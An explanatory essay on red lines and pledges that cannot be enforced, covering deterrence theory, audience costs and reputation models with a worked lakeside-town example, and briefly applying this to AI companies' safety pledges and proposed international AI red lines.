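# The credibility costs of red lines and pledges that cannot be enforced

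## What a red line is and what it takes to enforce one

A red line is a publicly stated limit. The speaker either warns that crossing it will bring a response or promises not to cross it. Governments draw red lines against rival states, campaigners ask for them in treaties, and companies publish them as rules for their own conduct. Robinson, Diehl and Pack note in *Crossing the Red Line*, a study of how international law limits such threats, that the phrase is fairly new to foreign policy but the practice is as old as threats. *Red Lines for War* (2015) opens with the best-known modern example, the line that President Barack Obama drew for the Syrian government on 20 August 2012.

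Some people draw red lines they cannot enforce. They may be unable to detect a violation, or they may lack the authority or the means to respond to one. If someone crosses the line and nothing happens, the audience may believe them less next time, perhaps on other subjects too. Scholars of international relations have long disagreed about whether audiences react this way. The dispute now bears on artificial intelligence because the Global Call for AI Red Lines urges governments to agree on international limits, and AI developers publish safety pledges that no outside body can enforce.

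### Threats, promises and belief

A threat announces a harm that will follow if somebody does a particular thing, or fails to do it. When a teacher says that the next interruption will mean detention, it is a threat only if the pupil can avoid detention by keeping quiet. As the economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, a chapter of his 1966 book on coercion, the pain has to appear to depend on what the victim does. A promise commits the speaker to act in a certain way, as when a shop promises to refund any customer who brings back a receipt. Most threats include a promise not to inflict the harm if the other person complies. "One more step and I shoot", an example from Schelling's next chapter, *The Art of Commitment*, stops a man only if he also believes that stopping will save him.

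Deterrence is the use of a threat to prevent an act. Compellence, Schelling's term, is the use of a threat to make someone act, often by stopping or undoing what they have already begun. He explained the difference with two cars. A driver who parks across another's path can just wait, and the other driver must decide whether to crash. It is harder for the blocked driver to make the parked one move, because he must build up so much speed that he can no longer stop and only the parked driver can prevent the collision. A compellent demand also needs a deadline and some indication of how much compliance is enough, whereas a deterrent threat can stand indefinitely.

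Red lines can deter or compel. President John F. Kennedy used one to deter on 22 October 1962, when he announced that the United States would treat any nuclear missile launched from Cuba against a country in the Western hemisphere as a Soviet attack on itself. Robinson and colleagues give Turkey's 1998 demand that Syria expel the PKK, a Kurdish militant group, as an example of compellence. Compellent threats are rare and succeed less often than deterrent ones, according to research reviewed in *Reputation and Status as Motives for War* (Dafoe, Renshon and Huth, 2014).

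A speaker can be exact about the limit and vague about the response, or vague about both. In the 1950s President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, announced that the United States might or might not respond to a Chinese attack on the island of Quemoy, depending on whether the attack looked like the start of an assault on Formosa, now usually called Taiwan. Such vagueness leaves the speaker free to do nothing and makes it harder to accuse the speaker later of breaking a commitment.

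Credibility is how likely an observer thinks an actor is to carry out a particular commitment. It depends more on the commitment than on the actor. Schelling remarked that nobody seemed to doubt that federal troops would defend California, but that he had heard Frenchmen doubt whether American troops would defend France. The two commitments had very different credibility even though they involved the same army under the same president.

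Resolve is the willingness to endure harm to carry out a commitment. Strikers who will go two months without pay have more of it than strikers who will go a week. Between states, the harm that matters most is usually war. The political scientist Jonathan Mercer, quoted in the online security policy magazine War on the Rocks, defines a state's resolve by how great a risk of war it will accept to get what it wants.

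A reputation is a belief about an actor's lasting traits that others form from its past conduct and use to predict its future conduct. For example, if a man has been late to dinner five times, his friends will expect him to be late again and tell him that dinner starts half an hour earlier than it does. Leaders worry about reputation too. According to War on the Rocks' *What American Credibility Myth?*, Mikhail Gorbachev considered possible damage to the Soviet Union's reputation one of the most important objections to leaving Afghanistan.

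An actor can have several reputations at once. A state may have one for repaying its debts and another for standing by its allies, so Dafoe and colleagues advise anyone using the word "reputation" to specify the trait and the observers. Two kinds matter most here. A reputation for resolve is the belief that an actor is unlikely to back down in a certain class of disputes. A reputation for honesty, which Dafoe and colleagues call a "signaling reputation", is the belief that an actor's statements match what it will do. A government that says it will not fight over a distant island, and then does not fight when a rival seizes it, has shown little resolve but has been completely honest. If it had sworn to defend the island and then stayed at home, a worried adviser would say it had damaged both reputations.

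### Detection, authority and capacity

Enforcing a red line takes the means to respond as well as the resolve. Fred Iklé, a strategist who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, argued in a 1961 article that catching the other side cheating on an arms treaty is not enough. The injured side must also be "politically, legally and militarily in a position to react effectively", a passage Roberts (2001) quotes in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*. Iklé's study for the RAND Corporation, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), had examined the same weakness, that the risk of detection may not deter a violator who does not expect the consequences to outweigh the gains.

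Enforcing a red line requires the ability to detect a violation, the authority to respond, and the capacity to penalize the violator or stop the act. A hypothetical lakeside town, for example, might announce that it will severely punish any factory that discharges solvent into the water, yet lack any of the three.

In one version of the story, the solvent is colourless and the town has no laboratory to test for it. The council means its threat and has the legal authority to impose ruinous fines, but it never fines anyone because it never learns of a violation.

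If the town had a laboratory but the factory were on the far shore, in the next county, the town's samples could provide strong evidence against the factory. Officials could present the results at public meetings, but they would have no right to fine a business outside their boundary, and the neighbouring county would have little reason to step in because it wants the jobs.

If the factory stayed where it was but national law capped the fine at 500 dollars a day, the town could detect every discharge and collect every fine without stopping the dumping. Dumping saves the owner 20,000 dollars a day, so the owner would treat the fines as a business expense.

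A little arithmetic ties these cases together. Let G be what the violator gains by crossing the line, p the chance that the other side detects it, q the chance that the other side then acts, and C the cost it imposes when it does. If the violator cares only about gains and losses, and keeps the gain even when caught, the threat deters only when

p × q × C > G.

Without a laboratory, p is zero, and without authority, q is zero or close to it. With the capped fine, p and q are both 1, but C is 500 and G is 20,000. Because the terms are multiplied, a high value for one cannot make up for a zero in another, and even partial weakness can sharply reduce the expected penalty. For example, a fine of 100,000 dollars with a one-in-ten chance of detection amounts to an expected fine of only 10,000 dollars. Resolve affects q, since a town with every right to act may still decide not to. Credibility is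 the violator's estimate of p × q, so a threat can be wholly credible and still fail. According to War on the Rocks, this happened with Saddam Hussein, who believed that the United States would act against him and chose to resist anyway.

Real cases are messier than the lake example. Detection, for instance, also involves persuading allies that a violation happened if a government wants them to help punish it. In the "Yellow Rain" affair, the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union and its proxies of using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. Roberts writes that many allies came away thinking that America could not keep its evidence straight. He adds that allies may find it more convenient to argue about evidence than to act on it, so not every dispute over proof is a real failure of detection.

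Enforcing a red line also requires deciding what counts as crossing it. Schelling describes a child who starts by wading at the water's edge, then goes a little deeper, until his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight. States also begin with intrusions too small to provoke a reaction and gradually enlarge them, so that no single step is clearly the violation, even though each one is visible.

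Robinson and colleagues concentrate on authority. International law allows a state to use force in self-defence against an armed attack, or with the approval of the United Nations Security Council, which requires nine votes and no veto from a permanent member. Many red lines concern something short of an attack, such as enriching uranium. A state that draws such a line may be threatening force it has no legal right to use, and its target may discount the threat for that reason. Lack of authority makes a response harder but does not always rule it out, so it is a weaker obstacle than the county boundary in the invented case. Powerful states can act without permission and sometimes do, and Robinson and colleagues say that legal considerations do not always decide the matter.

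The capacity to enforce a red line depends on the relationship between the two sides as much as on raw strength. In 1992 the United States threatened sanctions over a heavy-water reactor that Algeria was building in secret. The two countries had substantial economic ties, and Robinson and colleagues credit the threat with a major role in Algeria's decision to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty. North Korea trades little with anyone, so there is little trade to cut off. When Robinson and colleagues were writing, Iran and Syria were already under such heavy Western sanctions that few painful ones remained. A penalty can also be too mild by design. Iklé distinguished measures that only restore the situation before the treaty from measures that leave the violator worse off. He thought the milder kind a poor deterrent, since a country that expects nothing worse than a return to the starting point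 has little to lose by cheating.

Everything needed to enforce a red line was present in June 1945, when French troops under Charles de Gaulle occupied part of northern Italy against Allied plans. The Allies knew the troops were there, and President Truman could withhold the American supplies they depended on. He told de Gaulle that the French army would get no more supplies until it withdrew. According to Schelling, the message worked.

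### Unenforced and unenforceable

A red line can be enforceable and still go unenforced. Suppose the town has the laboratory, the jurisdiction and a fine that would bankrupt the factory's owner. The solvent goes into the lake and the laboratory reports it, but the mayor does nothing because the factory employs four hundred voters. Without the laboratory, the line would have been unenforceable from the day the town announced it. A visitor would see a dirty lake and a working factory in both cases, and could not tell the cases apart without knowing what the town was able to do.

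The boundary between the two is not always sharp. A town without a laboratory might hire one, and a state without allies might find some. The sensible test is whether the speaker had the means to enforce the commitment, or could have got them in time to respond. A commitment can also change category, for example when an adversary moves a weapons programme underground or a legislature abolishes the agency that did the inspecting.

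Red lines sometimes hold even when they can't be enforced. Schelling borrows a character from Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent*, a maker of explosives who walks freely past the London police because he carries a flask of nitroglycerin and keeps a hand on the trigger. The man explains that he is protected by the police's belief that he would use the explosive, not by having it. His flask is real, but a flask of water would have protected him just as well as long as nobody checked. A bluff harms the bluffer only when somebody calls it, and the harm may then depend on how many people had already guessed that he was bluffing.

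### Threats against others and promises about oneself

A red line can also be a promise about the speaker's own conduct. Suppose the factory, rather than the town, puts up a sign saying that it will never discharge solvent into the lake. The factory is able to keep this promise and will know at once if it has broken it, but enforcement depends on whether outsiders can find out, have the right to object, and can penalize the factory. Unlike a threat to punish others, which is unenforceable when the speaker lacks the means to carry it out, a promise about oneself is unenforceable when everyone else lacks the means to enforce it.

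Most pledges by AI companies are promises about their own conduct. Tech Policy Press' *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law* objects that Americans who count on Anthropic's limits on surveillance therefore have only the preferences of the company's leaders to protect them. In an international agreement on AI, each government that signed would make a promise about its own conduct and, if the agreement were enforceable, also join in a threat against the others.

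David Manheim, writing on the internet forum LessWrong, thinks red lines are worth having only if "they have force behind them", and that drawing lines nobody can enforce makes breaking them inevitable. He retells a joke in which a reservoir is about to run dry and the officials in charge move the "Do Not Drink Below This Line" sign five feet down. Promises about one's own conduct carry a similar risk, because the person bound by the line is often the one who can move it. But "inevitable" is too strong, since people may keep a pledge that nobody can enforce. A factory owner who pledges not to pollute a lake may keep the pledge because he drinks the water, or because he keeps his promises. Outsiders who rely on an unenforceable pledge are relying on the speaker's motives, which can be good or bad and can change.

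### Two questions about the cost

A credibility cost is a fall in how far people believe an actor's other commitments after one has gone unenforced. The town that did nothing about the solvent has also said that it will tow any car left in the fire lane. If more drivers now park there because they expect no tow truck, the town has incurred a credibility cost. If they see the tow truck waiting at the corner and park elsewhere, it has not. According to a review article, *Redefining the Debate Over Reputation and Credibility in International Security* (2020), recent books had moved the field towards agreement that reputation matters in world politics, but researchers had focused too narrowly on reputation for resolve and neglected other kinds. That gap makes the research less useful for studying company pledges, where honesty is more often in doubt than resolve.

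The audience's reaction may depend on whether it knew that the means of enforcement were missing. Suppose the local paper had reported in the spring that the town had closed its laboratory. Drivers who read the paper might excuse the town for failing to act against the factory, or they might hold the warning itself against the mayor. Each driver may also know about the laboratory without knowing whether the others do. Dafoe and colleagues observe that a humiliation does much less damage when the people who saw it do not know that others saw it too.

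## Why a public commitment is costly to abandon

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) and *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling argued that people can make a threat more believable by making it impossible to back out, or by ensuring that backing out would hurt them. For example, a government could privately plan to send its navy if a neighbour invades an island. Announcing the plan adds no ships, but it gives critics a statement to quote if the navy stays in port. Schelling thought this exposure made the announcement useful.

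### Giving up the chance to retreat

Schelling was working on a problem in American nuclear strategy. In 1954, Dulles announced that the United States would answer even minor attacks on its allies with a general nuclear war against the Soviet Union (Reiter 2025, *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*). The Soviet Union would have struck back, so a president who carried out the threat would have destroyed his own country to defend part of an ally's territory. Anyone who expected the president to consider this before acting had little reason to believe the threat.

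Schelling's remedy was to change the choice the president would face on that day. Odysseus did something similar when he had his crew tie him to the mast so he could hear the Sirens without steering onto the rocks. In the Peloponnesian Wars, enemies who made peace sometimes exchanged hostages, whom the other side would kill if the agreement broke down. A reputation can serve as a hostage too. *Selling Schelling Short*, a study of how later scholars have read Schelling, quotes him as calling the pledge of one's reputation a potent means of commitment and sometimes the only one.

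A union about to bargain with a dozen employers can tell the first that a concession now would weaken its position in the other eleven talks. An employer with one plant and one union has no other talks to point to, so the union has the advantage.

Commitments are interdependent when people who see one of them broken start to doubt the rest. Schelling put this most starkly when he argued that the United States had to react in one place during the Cold War because otherwise the Soviets would not believe it would react in another. He wrote that thirty thousand Americans had died in Korea to save face for the United States, and that it was "undoubtedly worth it". Daryl Press, Jonathan Mercer and Ted Hopf, political scientists who doubt that retreats damage credibility, took such passages as a claim that all commitments are interdependent.

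*Selling Schelling Short* defends a narrower reading of Schelling. His famous passages concern two rivals who expected to keep confronting each other, which he called continuous negotiation. The opponent who sees a retreat is then the same one who later decides whether to push. Schelling also wrote that the value of face "is not absolute" and that preserving it is not worth the risk every time. He doubted that the United States could identify itself with Pakistan in quite the same way as with Britain. The narrower reading fits his books better, since these qualifications are his own. But officials often acted on the broad version. Dean Rusk, secretary of state during the Vietnam War, called the integrity of the American commitment "the principal pillar of peace throughout the world".

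### Audience costs

Staking a reputation on a pledge persuades others only if losing that reputation would hurt. The political scientist James Fearon proposed that a leader's own public could impose that harm. An audience cost is the penalty that an actor's own public or supporters impose for making a commitment and then backing down. For an elected leader, it might be a fall in the polls or a lost election.

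Fearon's *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994) models a crisis as a war of attrition, a contest in which each side waits for the other to give up. At every moment a leader can attack, back down or escalate. A leader who backs down incurs an audience cost, which grows as the public confrontation goes on.

Rising audience costs can trap a government. Suppose that fighting over the island is worth −6 to it, after weighing the deaths and expense against what it might win, and that the audience cost of backing down starts at zero and rises by one unit a day. On the third day, backing down is worth −3, so a government that had to choose would back down. On the seventh day, backing down is worth −7, so it would rather fight, although the island is worth no more than it was a week earlier.

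A government that cared little about the island would probably have backed down early, when it had little to lose by doing so. The neighbour can therefore infer that a government still threatening war on the fifth day is more likely to mean it. If either side learns in time that the other can no longer back down, it can give way. But if both reach that point before either finds out, they fight a war that both might have avoided at the start.

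Fearon argued that once a crisis has begun, who backs down depends on whose audience would punish a retreat more. Publicly known differences in military strength or interests have no direct effect at that point, because leaders already took them into account when they chose to enter the crisis. Democracies, whose voters can remove a leader, should therefore back down less often than dictatorships and find it easier to show that they are serious.

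Fearon distinguished the audience cost from the loss of whatever was in dispute. A government that lets its neighbour keep a disputed island loses the island whether or not it threatened war. The audience cost is the extra punishment for making the threat and then backing down. Snyder and Borghard (2011) insist on this distinction in *The Cost of Empty Threats* because voters' anger about the island is easily mistaken for anger about the bluff.

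### Tied hands and missing means

A later article, *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997), compares two ways a leader can show that a commitment is serious. He can tie his hands by creating an audience cost that he bears only if he fails to follow through, or he can sink costs in advance, for example by mobilizing troops, which he bears whatever happens next.

Tying hands comes down to one comparison. Let a be the audience cost of backing down and w the value of enforcing the line, which is negative if enforcement costs more than it gains. Backing down yields −a, so when someone crosses the line, the speaker enforces it only if

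w > −a.

If enforcing is worth −6, the speaker backs down when the audience cost is 2 but enforces when a more public commitment has raised that cost to 8.

All this assumes that the speaker can enforce the commitment. Consider again the lakeside town with no laboratory, and suppose the mayor vows to resign if any factory that dumps solvent escapes a fine. The vow might raise a from 2 to 50, but it does not help the council work out which factory to fine. When somebody tests the line, the mayor can only back down and suffer the loss a. Announcing the commitment more publicly increases that loss without making enforcement possible.

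The audience cost may be delayed. If nobody can detect the solvent, nobody can blame the mayor for ignoring it until someone, such as a visiting chemist, tests the water. In the version with the capped fine, the mayor can say that the town kept its word, even though the factory is still dumping. Voters who cared about the lake may punish him anyway, but strictly speaking that is not an audience cost.

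Sunk costs are evidence of resolve because only a government that cares about an island will spend a fortune preparing to defend it. A neighbour can infer this from the spending even though the money is gone by the time the government has to choose between fighting and giving way. Fearon found that leaders do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs. A leader with tied hands loses nothing if the target complies, whereas one who has mobilized has already spent the money. But tying hands also brings a greater risk of war.

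Some spending does both jobs. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, pointed out that a state must pay for mobilized troops whether or not war comes, but that the troops also make it more likely to win if it does. They therefore raise w. A laboratory would do the same for the town. The council would have to pay for it even if no factory dumped anything, and the factories would know that the town could catch them.

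### When a bluff pays

If a speaker without means simply pays when somebody tests the line, it may seem odd that anyone announces such a line. But the target might comply. Suppose that compliance is worth 10 to the speaker, that exposure as a bluffer costs 5, and that the target complies with probability p. On average, the announcement is worth

10p − 5(1 − p),

or 15p − 5, which is above zero only if p is greater than one third. A bluffer with these payoffs can afford to fail almost two times in three. More generally, if compliance is worth b and exposure costs a, the announcement pays only if p is greater than a/(a + b).

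Sounding tougher increases the speaker's loss from exposure, so the target must comply more often for the announcement to be worthwhile. If exposure would mean a loss of 20, the target must comply more than two thirds of the time. The bigger stake may frighten a target who believes the speaker could act, but it will not frighten one who knows the speaker cannot.

The threshold of one third is also too low in most real cases. Some targets would have complied without any announcement. If there is a one in five chance that this one would have, silence is worth 2, and the announcement is better than silence only if p is above 7/15, or nearly one half. Exposure may also damage the town's other warnings. If drivers stop believing the sign about towing cars from the fire lane, and the town loses another 5 as a result, the threshold rises from one third to one half even if nobody would have complied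 without the announcement.

A deterrent threat can stand indefinitely, so the risk of a bluff being exposed accumulates over time. Suppose that a bluff has an 80 per cent chance of surviving each year, and that the speaker gains the 10 only if it survives for five years. The chance of that is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33 per cent, which is slightly too low to make the bluff worthwhile, even though it is likely to survive any given year.

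In Fearon's 1997 model, governments don't bluff in equilibrium, where nobody could do better by changing only their own behaviour. If bluffers could profit from making the same announcement as serious governments, targets would have reason to discount it, so serious governments stake enough to make copying them unattractive. Fearon acknowledged, in a passage that Snyder and Borghard discuss, that real leaders often make vaguely threatening statements and later back down. In Slantchev's model, where mobilizing also improves the chance of victory, some governments still bluff in equilibrium.

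### What voters punish

Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, used experiments in public opinion surveys to provide the first direct evidence that voters impose audience costs. Participants read about a country that had invaded its neighbour. In one version, the American president said the United States would stay out, and it did. In another, he threatened to use force and then did nothing. The United States stayed out of the war in both versions, so any difference in how people rated the president came from the threat. Tomz also varied circumstances such as the invader's motive and power, and found audience costs across a wide range of them.

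Participants judged the president who made an empty threat very unfavourably. Among those who explained their disapproval, 72 per cent objected that he had said one thing and done another. The share was 61 per cent excluding people who thought he was incompetent for misreading the situation.

In Fearon's model, leaders can raise their audience costs step by step during a crisis. Tomz's results support this only partly. He found that audience costs were higher when leaders backed down after fighting had begun, but he did not find that a show of force beforehand raised the audience costs of an empty threat. Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, concluded that models like Fearon's do not represent crisis bargaining very well if leaders lack this control. Their experiment showed that presidents have some control, because a president's rhetoric can make audience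 costs larger or smaller.

Presidents can also offer reasons for backing down. In a similar experiment by Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz (2012), the president sometimes explained that new information had made it wise to back down. Snyder and Borghard quote an earlier draft in which Levendusky and Horowitz reported that audience costs "shrink dramatically" when the president can shape how the public sees the crisis.

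In *Backing Out or Backing In?* (2015), Levy, McKoy and colleagues tested again whether new information excuses a reversal. They also added a case that earlier researchers had ignored, in which a president promises to stay out of a conflict and then sends troops. They divided 2,226 participants into six groups of about 370. Some read about this president, and others about one who threatened to intervene and then stayed out. Participants punished both presidents, but they were harder on the one who abandoned a threat. Citing new information helped both. The benefit was larger for the president who abandoned a threat, and participants rewarded him for changing course when he cited it.

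The excuse of new information is less useful to someone who never had the means to follow through. A mayor who knew in the spring that the town had no laboratory would struggle to claim in the autumn that he had just found out. Levy and colleagues did not test such a case, since their president could always have sent the troops. Their finding about broken promises to stay out of a conflict is more relevant to pledges about the speaker's own conduct, including those of AI companies. It suggests that people punish inconsistency even when no threat is involved, although customers and employees may judge a company differently than Americans judge a president.

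Researchers disagree about how much of the measured penalty is for inconsistency. *Decomposing Audience Costs* (Kertzer and Brutger, 2016) separates the penalty for inconsistency from a "belligerence cost", the penalty for threatening force in the first place. For example, 60 per cent of voters might approve of a president who stays out, and 40 per cent of one who threatens force and backs down. If the threat alone would have cut approval to 50 per cent, only half of that 20-point gap is the penalty for breaking his word.

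The difference matters for anyone hoping to bind themselves with a public threat. A president incurs the belligerence cost as soon as he makes the threat, and carrying it out does not undo that cost. Only the penalty for inconsistency gives him a reason to stand firm. *What is the mechanism underlying audience costs?* (2019) extends the criticism to the experimental scenarios, arguing that they mix different reasons for disapproval, including incompetence.

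Party loyalty does not seem to fully protect a leader who backs down from a threat. *Is There a Trump Effect?*, a 2019 article, describes an experiment in which both Republicans and Democrats disapproved when Donald Trump made a threat and backed down. Justifying the retreat reduced the disapproval. Because researchers presented the threat to participants, the experiment cannot show how often voters notice empty threats on their own.

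### Looking for audience costs in real crises

Snyder and Borghard studied crises since 1945, especially those in which democracies threatened authoritarian states. They found no clear case of what would have been the most convincing evidence, a public that opposed military action before a threat and then punished its leader for failing to carry the threat out. Britain's ultimatum in the Suez crisis of 1956 was the clearest threat they studied, and the British public did not punish its government for backing down. Americans did punish their president in the Iran hostage crisis, but Snyder and Borghard found that audience costs, the domestic penalties for backing down from a threat, were only a secondary influence, in a few cases where the public had favoured a hard line before any threat.

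The Fashoda crisis of 1898 shows how hard it is to separate audience costs from public anger over the dispute itself. When British and French forces confronted each other at Fashoda, on the Nile, Britain's prime minister, Lord Salisbury, published his government's uncompromising letters to France, and observers thought he had left himself no way to retreat. The political scientist Kenneth Schultz has used the episode to illustrate audience costs. But the British public was furious as soon as it learned of the French advance, and ministers were pressing Salisbury to stand firm before he published anything. Snyder and Borghard conclude that public anger explains the commitment, so audience costs add little to the explanation.

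They also think leaders rarely expose themselves so fully. Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing (1977) studied twentieth-century crises and found no threats that created a commitment the speaker did not already have. Leaders preferred to warn of "grave consequences" without saying which ones. When they backed down, they could say that the opponent's act was not quite the one they had warned about, or that a minor gesture such as an Olympic boycott had fulfilled the threat. A red line that names the forbidden act and the response makes such excuses much harder to use.

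The historian Marc Trachtenberg also found little evidence of audience costs in real crises, as did Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser in a 2012 study. Downes and Sechser had earlier noticed a flaw in several well-known statistical studies that seemed to support the theory. Most of the disputes in those studies' databases involved no threat of the relevant kind, so a democracy's success in them could not show that its threats were more believable.

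Defenders of the theory reply that few leaders are punished for backing down because those who would be punished most severely avoid making threats they might have to abandon. The largest audience costs are therefore the ones historians are least likely to see, and the rarity of punishment does not show that these costs are small. Schultz makes this argument, and it is a good explanation.

Audience cost theory works less well for the leaders who did back down. Some made clear threats and publicly abandoned them, and the theory implies that they should have suffered for it. Snyder and Borghard add that a threat cannot gain force from audience costs unless the leader risks incurring them. The target must also understand that risk, and authoritarian governments do not seem to have thought about democratic voters in the way the theory requires. But a leader who stood firm because he feared the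 voters may not have written that down, so the historical record could understate the effect.

*Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* (2018) estimates audience costs for 125 countries by finding the values that best explain actual disputes under a statistical model of conflict between states. Higher audience costs made a country more likely to stand firm and its opponents more likely to back down, as Fearon would expect. They also made the country more likely to start disputes, because it could count on this advantage. The method can estimate audience costs even though visible punishments are scarce, but the accuracy of the estimates depends on the model.

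Reiter argues that leaders mostly refuse to tie their hands. Doing so could make some threats more credible, but leaders would lose the ability to stay out of the wrong war, which since 1945 could be a nuclear one. They prefer to sink costs, which leaves the decision open. By Reiter's account, every alliance treaty since 1945 has wording flexible enough to let a member stay out of a war without violating the treaty, which protects the member from the charge of breaking its word. But potential attackers can also see that flexibility, and Snyder and Borghard warn that a threat with a visible way out may give the speaker less leverage.

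## What observers learn when a line is crossed and nothing happens

A leader's audience costs come from his own side. Rivals, allies and bystanders cannot vote him out, but they have to decide what to expect from his other commitments, and to do that they need to know why he did nothing.

Suppose a mayor announces fines for dumping solvent in the lake. A former employee then tells the local paper that a factory has been doing it, and the town council imposes no fine. The council may have lacked the resolve to fight the factory's lawyers, or it may have been willing to fight but had no laboratory to prove the case. Or the mayor may never have intended to collect any fines. The explanation matters to the owner of a nearby sawmill who wants to break the noise rules by running his saws at night. If the council lacked resolve, it will probably tolerate the noise too, but if it only lacked a laboratory,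 he should keep his saws off at night, because the council doesn't need one to detect noise.

### Resolve and means

Bayes' rule shows how far evidence should move a belief by comparing how likely the evidence would be if the belief were true with how likely it would be if the belief were false. Suppose, using invented numbers, that residents initially put the probability that the council has resolve at 0.6 and the probability that it has the means at m. They treat the two as independent, so learning about one wouldn't change their estimate of the other.

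The council fines the factory only if it has both. Without resolve it never does, and with resolve it fails to do so only when it lacks the means, which has probability 1 − m. When residents see no fine, their belief in the council's resolve becomes

0.6(1 − m) / [0.6(1 − m) + 0.4].

If they had put the chance of means at 0.8, the result would be 0.12/0.52, or about 0.23. At 0.2, it would be 0.48/0.88, or about 0.55.

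| Belief in means beforehand | Belief in resolve after no fine | Belief in means after no fine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.23 | 0.62 |
| 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.09 |
| 0 | 0.60 | 0 |

On these assumptions, observers learn nothing about resolve from inaction over a line that everyone knows to be unenforceable. Towing a car from the town's fire lane, for example, takes only resolve, since the tow truck stands outside the town hall. A driver who had been fairly sure that the town had a laboratory now sees a 23 per cent chance of a tow, down from 60, while a driver who read in the spring that the laboratory had closed still sees a 60 per cent chance. Unless something changes, neither driver should expect a fine for dumping paint, because enforcing that ban takes the same resolve and the same laboratory, and the council has just shown that it lacks at least one of the two.

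Later news can change these beliefs again. If an auditor finds that the laboratory was working all along, belief in the council's resolve drops to zero. If the laboratory had burned down, belief in its resolve returns to 0.6. A council accused of weakness therefore has a reason to say it lacked the means, whether or not it is weak, so residents will want proof of the fire. Every other factory also learns from this claim that nobody is testing the water.

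The assumption that resolve and means are independent is often wrong. A council that cared about the lake would probably have bought a laboratory. Suppose nine in ten councils with resolve own one, and only three in ten without it do. An observer who learns that the town has no laboratory then lowers the probability that it has resolve from 0.6 to 0.06/0.34, or about 0.18, before anyone has dumped anything. So a lack of means is a good excuse only if the speaker could not easily have acquired them. The county boundary is a better excuse than the missing laboratory, because the council could not have moved it however much it cared.

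### A reputation for honesty

A town with a good excuse may keep its reputation for resolve, but announcing fines it could not impose can still damage its reputation for honesty.

Diplomats rely heavily on what game theorists call cheap talk. It is not obvious why anyone believes it, since a government that will not fight can issue the same warning as one that will. Fearon argued that domestic audiences make such warnings credible. *The Might of the Pen* (Anne Sartori, 2002) offers another explanation, which is that states deal with each other repeatedly. Sartori modelled diplomacy as an endlessly repeated game in which similar states face different situations over time. A state with a great deal at stake today may have little at stake next year, and its rival cannot see how much is at stake at any given time. The rival can only judge by whether the state has told the truth before. If it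 has, its warnings carry information. A state caught bluffing finds it harder to communicate and is less likely to get what it wants in the near future.

Suppose a bluff over a minor island has an even chance of winning something worth 3, and that being believed is worth 2 a year. If the bluff fails, the state's warnings will be useless for five years. On average, the bluff gains 1.5 and loses 5, so the state does better to admit that it will not fight for the island and save its warnings for something it would fight for. In Sartori's theory, a government can give way often without losing its credibility, as long as it did not first threaten to stand firm.

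Cheap talk can work in the laboratory too. In *Can Cheap Talk Deter?*, Tingley and Walter (2011) had participants play a game in which a defender could threaten a possible challenger at no cost. The threats deterred challengers in the early rounds. Defenders also became more eager to fight after making threats, which gave challengers some reason to take the threats seriously.

A second invented example shows what one failure can do to a reputation for honesty. Honest speakers fail to follow through 10 per cent of the time, because circumstances change or they misjudged something. Bluffers fail 70 per cent of the time. Observers start with a 0.7 probability that the speaker is honest, so they expect follow-through with probability

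0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.72.

Then someone crosses a line and nothing happens. The chance of a failure was 0.28, of which honest speakers account for only 0.07, so the belief that this speaker is honest falls to 0.07/0.28, or 0.25. The expected follow-through on the next line becomes

0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.45.

The credibility cost is 27 percentage points, and it affects a line that nobody has yet crossed.

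If everyone already knows that the speaker cannot enforce a warning, observers learn nothing when no fine follows, because they never expected one. But they can learn something from the warning itself, because honest speakers seldom threaten what they cannot do. If one in ten of an honest speaker's warnings is knowingly empty, compared with seven in ten of a bluffer's, then an empty warning lowers observers' belief that the mayor is honest from 0.7 to 0.25 on the day he issues it. He can avoid most of this loss by saying openly that the town cannot test the water and is asking factories to cooperate. If a factory then refuses, its refusal does not show that he lied.

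When observers judge a threat, they seem to consider whether the speaker can carry it out. In a review of McManus's *Statements of Resolve*, Jin Mun Jeong credits the book with showing that a leader's ability to follow through helps determine whether such statements change an adversary's behaviour. A threat that the speaker plainly cannot carry out may therefore have little effect on its target and still make the speaker look dishonest.

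Some speakers make pledges before they know whether they can carry them out. Fudenberg, Gao and Pei (2022) studied a player who makes repeated announcements to a series of short-sighted opponents. If the player knows which actions are feasible before speaking, keeping their word builds a reputation for honesty whenever opponents had doubted them. If the player has to speak first, their reputation may get worse on average, even if they keep every promise that turns out to be feasible. A council takes this risk if it announces fines in March but doesn't learn until June whether the budget covers a laboratory. Residents who see no fine in July may not know about the budget.

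### Whether the leader or the country bears the loss

A town can elect a new mayor. Whether that repairs the damage depends on whether people distrusted the mayor or the town.

In *Honest Threats*, Guisinger and Smith (2002) used a model where others believe diplomatic statements only if the speaker's record is clean, and compared records that belong to the country with records that belong to the leader. In both cases, leaders keep their word so that others will believe them in later crises. Changing leaders does not restore credibility if the record belongs to the country, but if it belongs to the leader, citizens have a reason to remove one who is caught bluffing, because the successor starts with a clean record. This explains why voters might punish an empty threat even if they were glad to avoid the war, which was a gap in the theory of audience costs. The model also predicts that diplomacy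 works better for leaders whom citizens can remove.

Evidence suggests that both countries and their leaders acquire reputations for standing firm or backing down. In *Leader Influence and Reputation Formation in World Politics*, Renshon, Dafoe and Huth ran two survey experiments, one about unnamed countries A and B and one about a detailed conflict between the United States and Iran. Participants estimated how likely a country was to stand firm after being told whether it had stood firm or backed down before. Past behavior had a large effect on these estimates even when a previous leader had made the earlier decision. The effect was about one and a half times as large when the current leader had made it.

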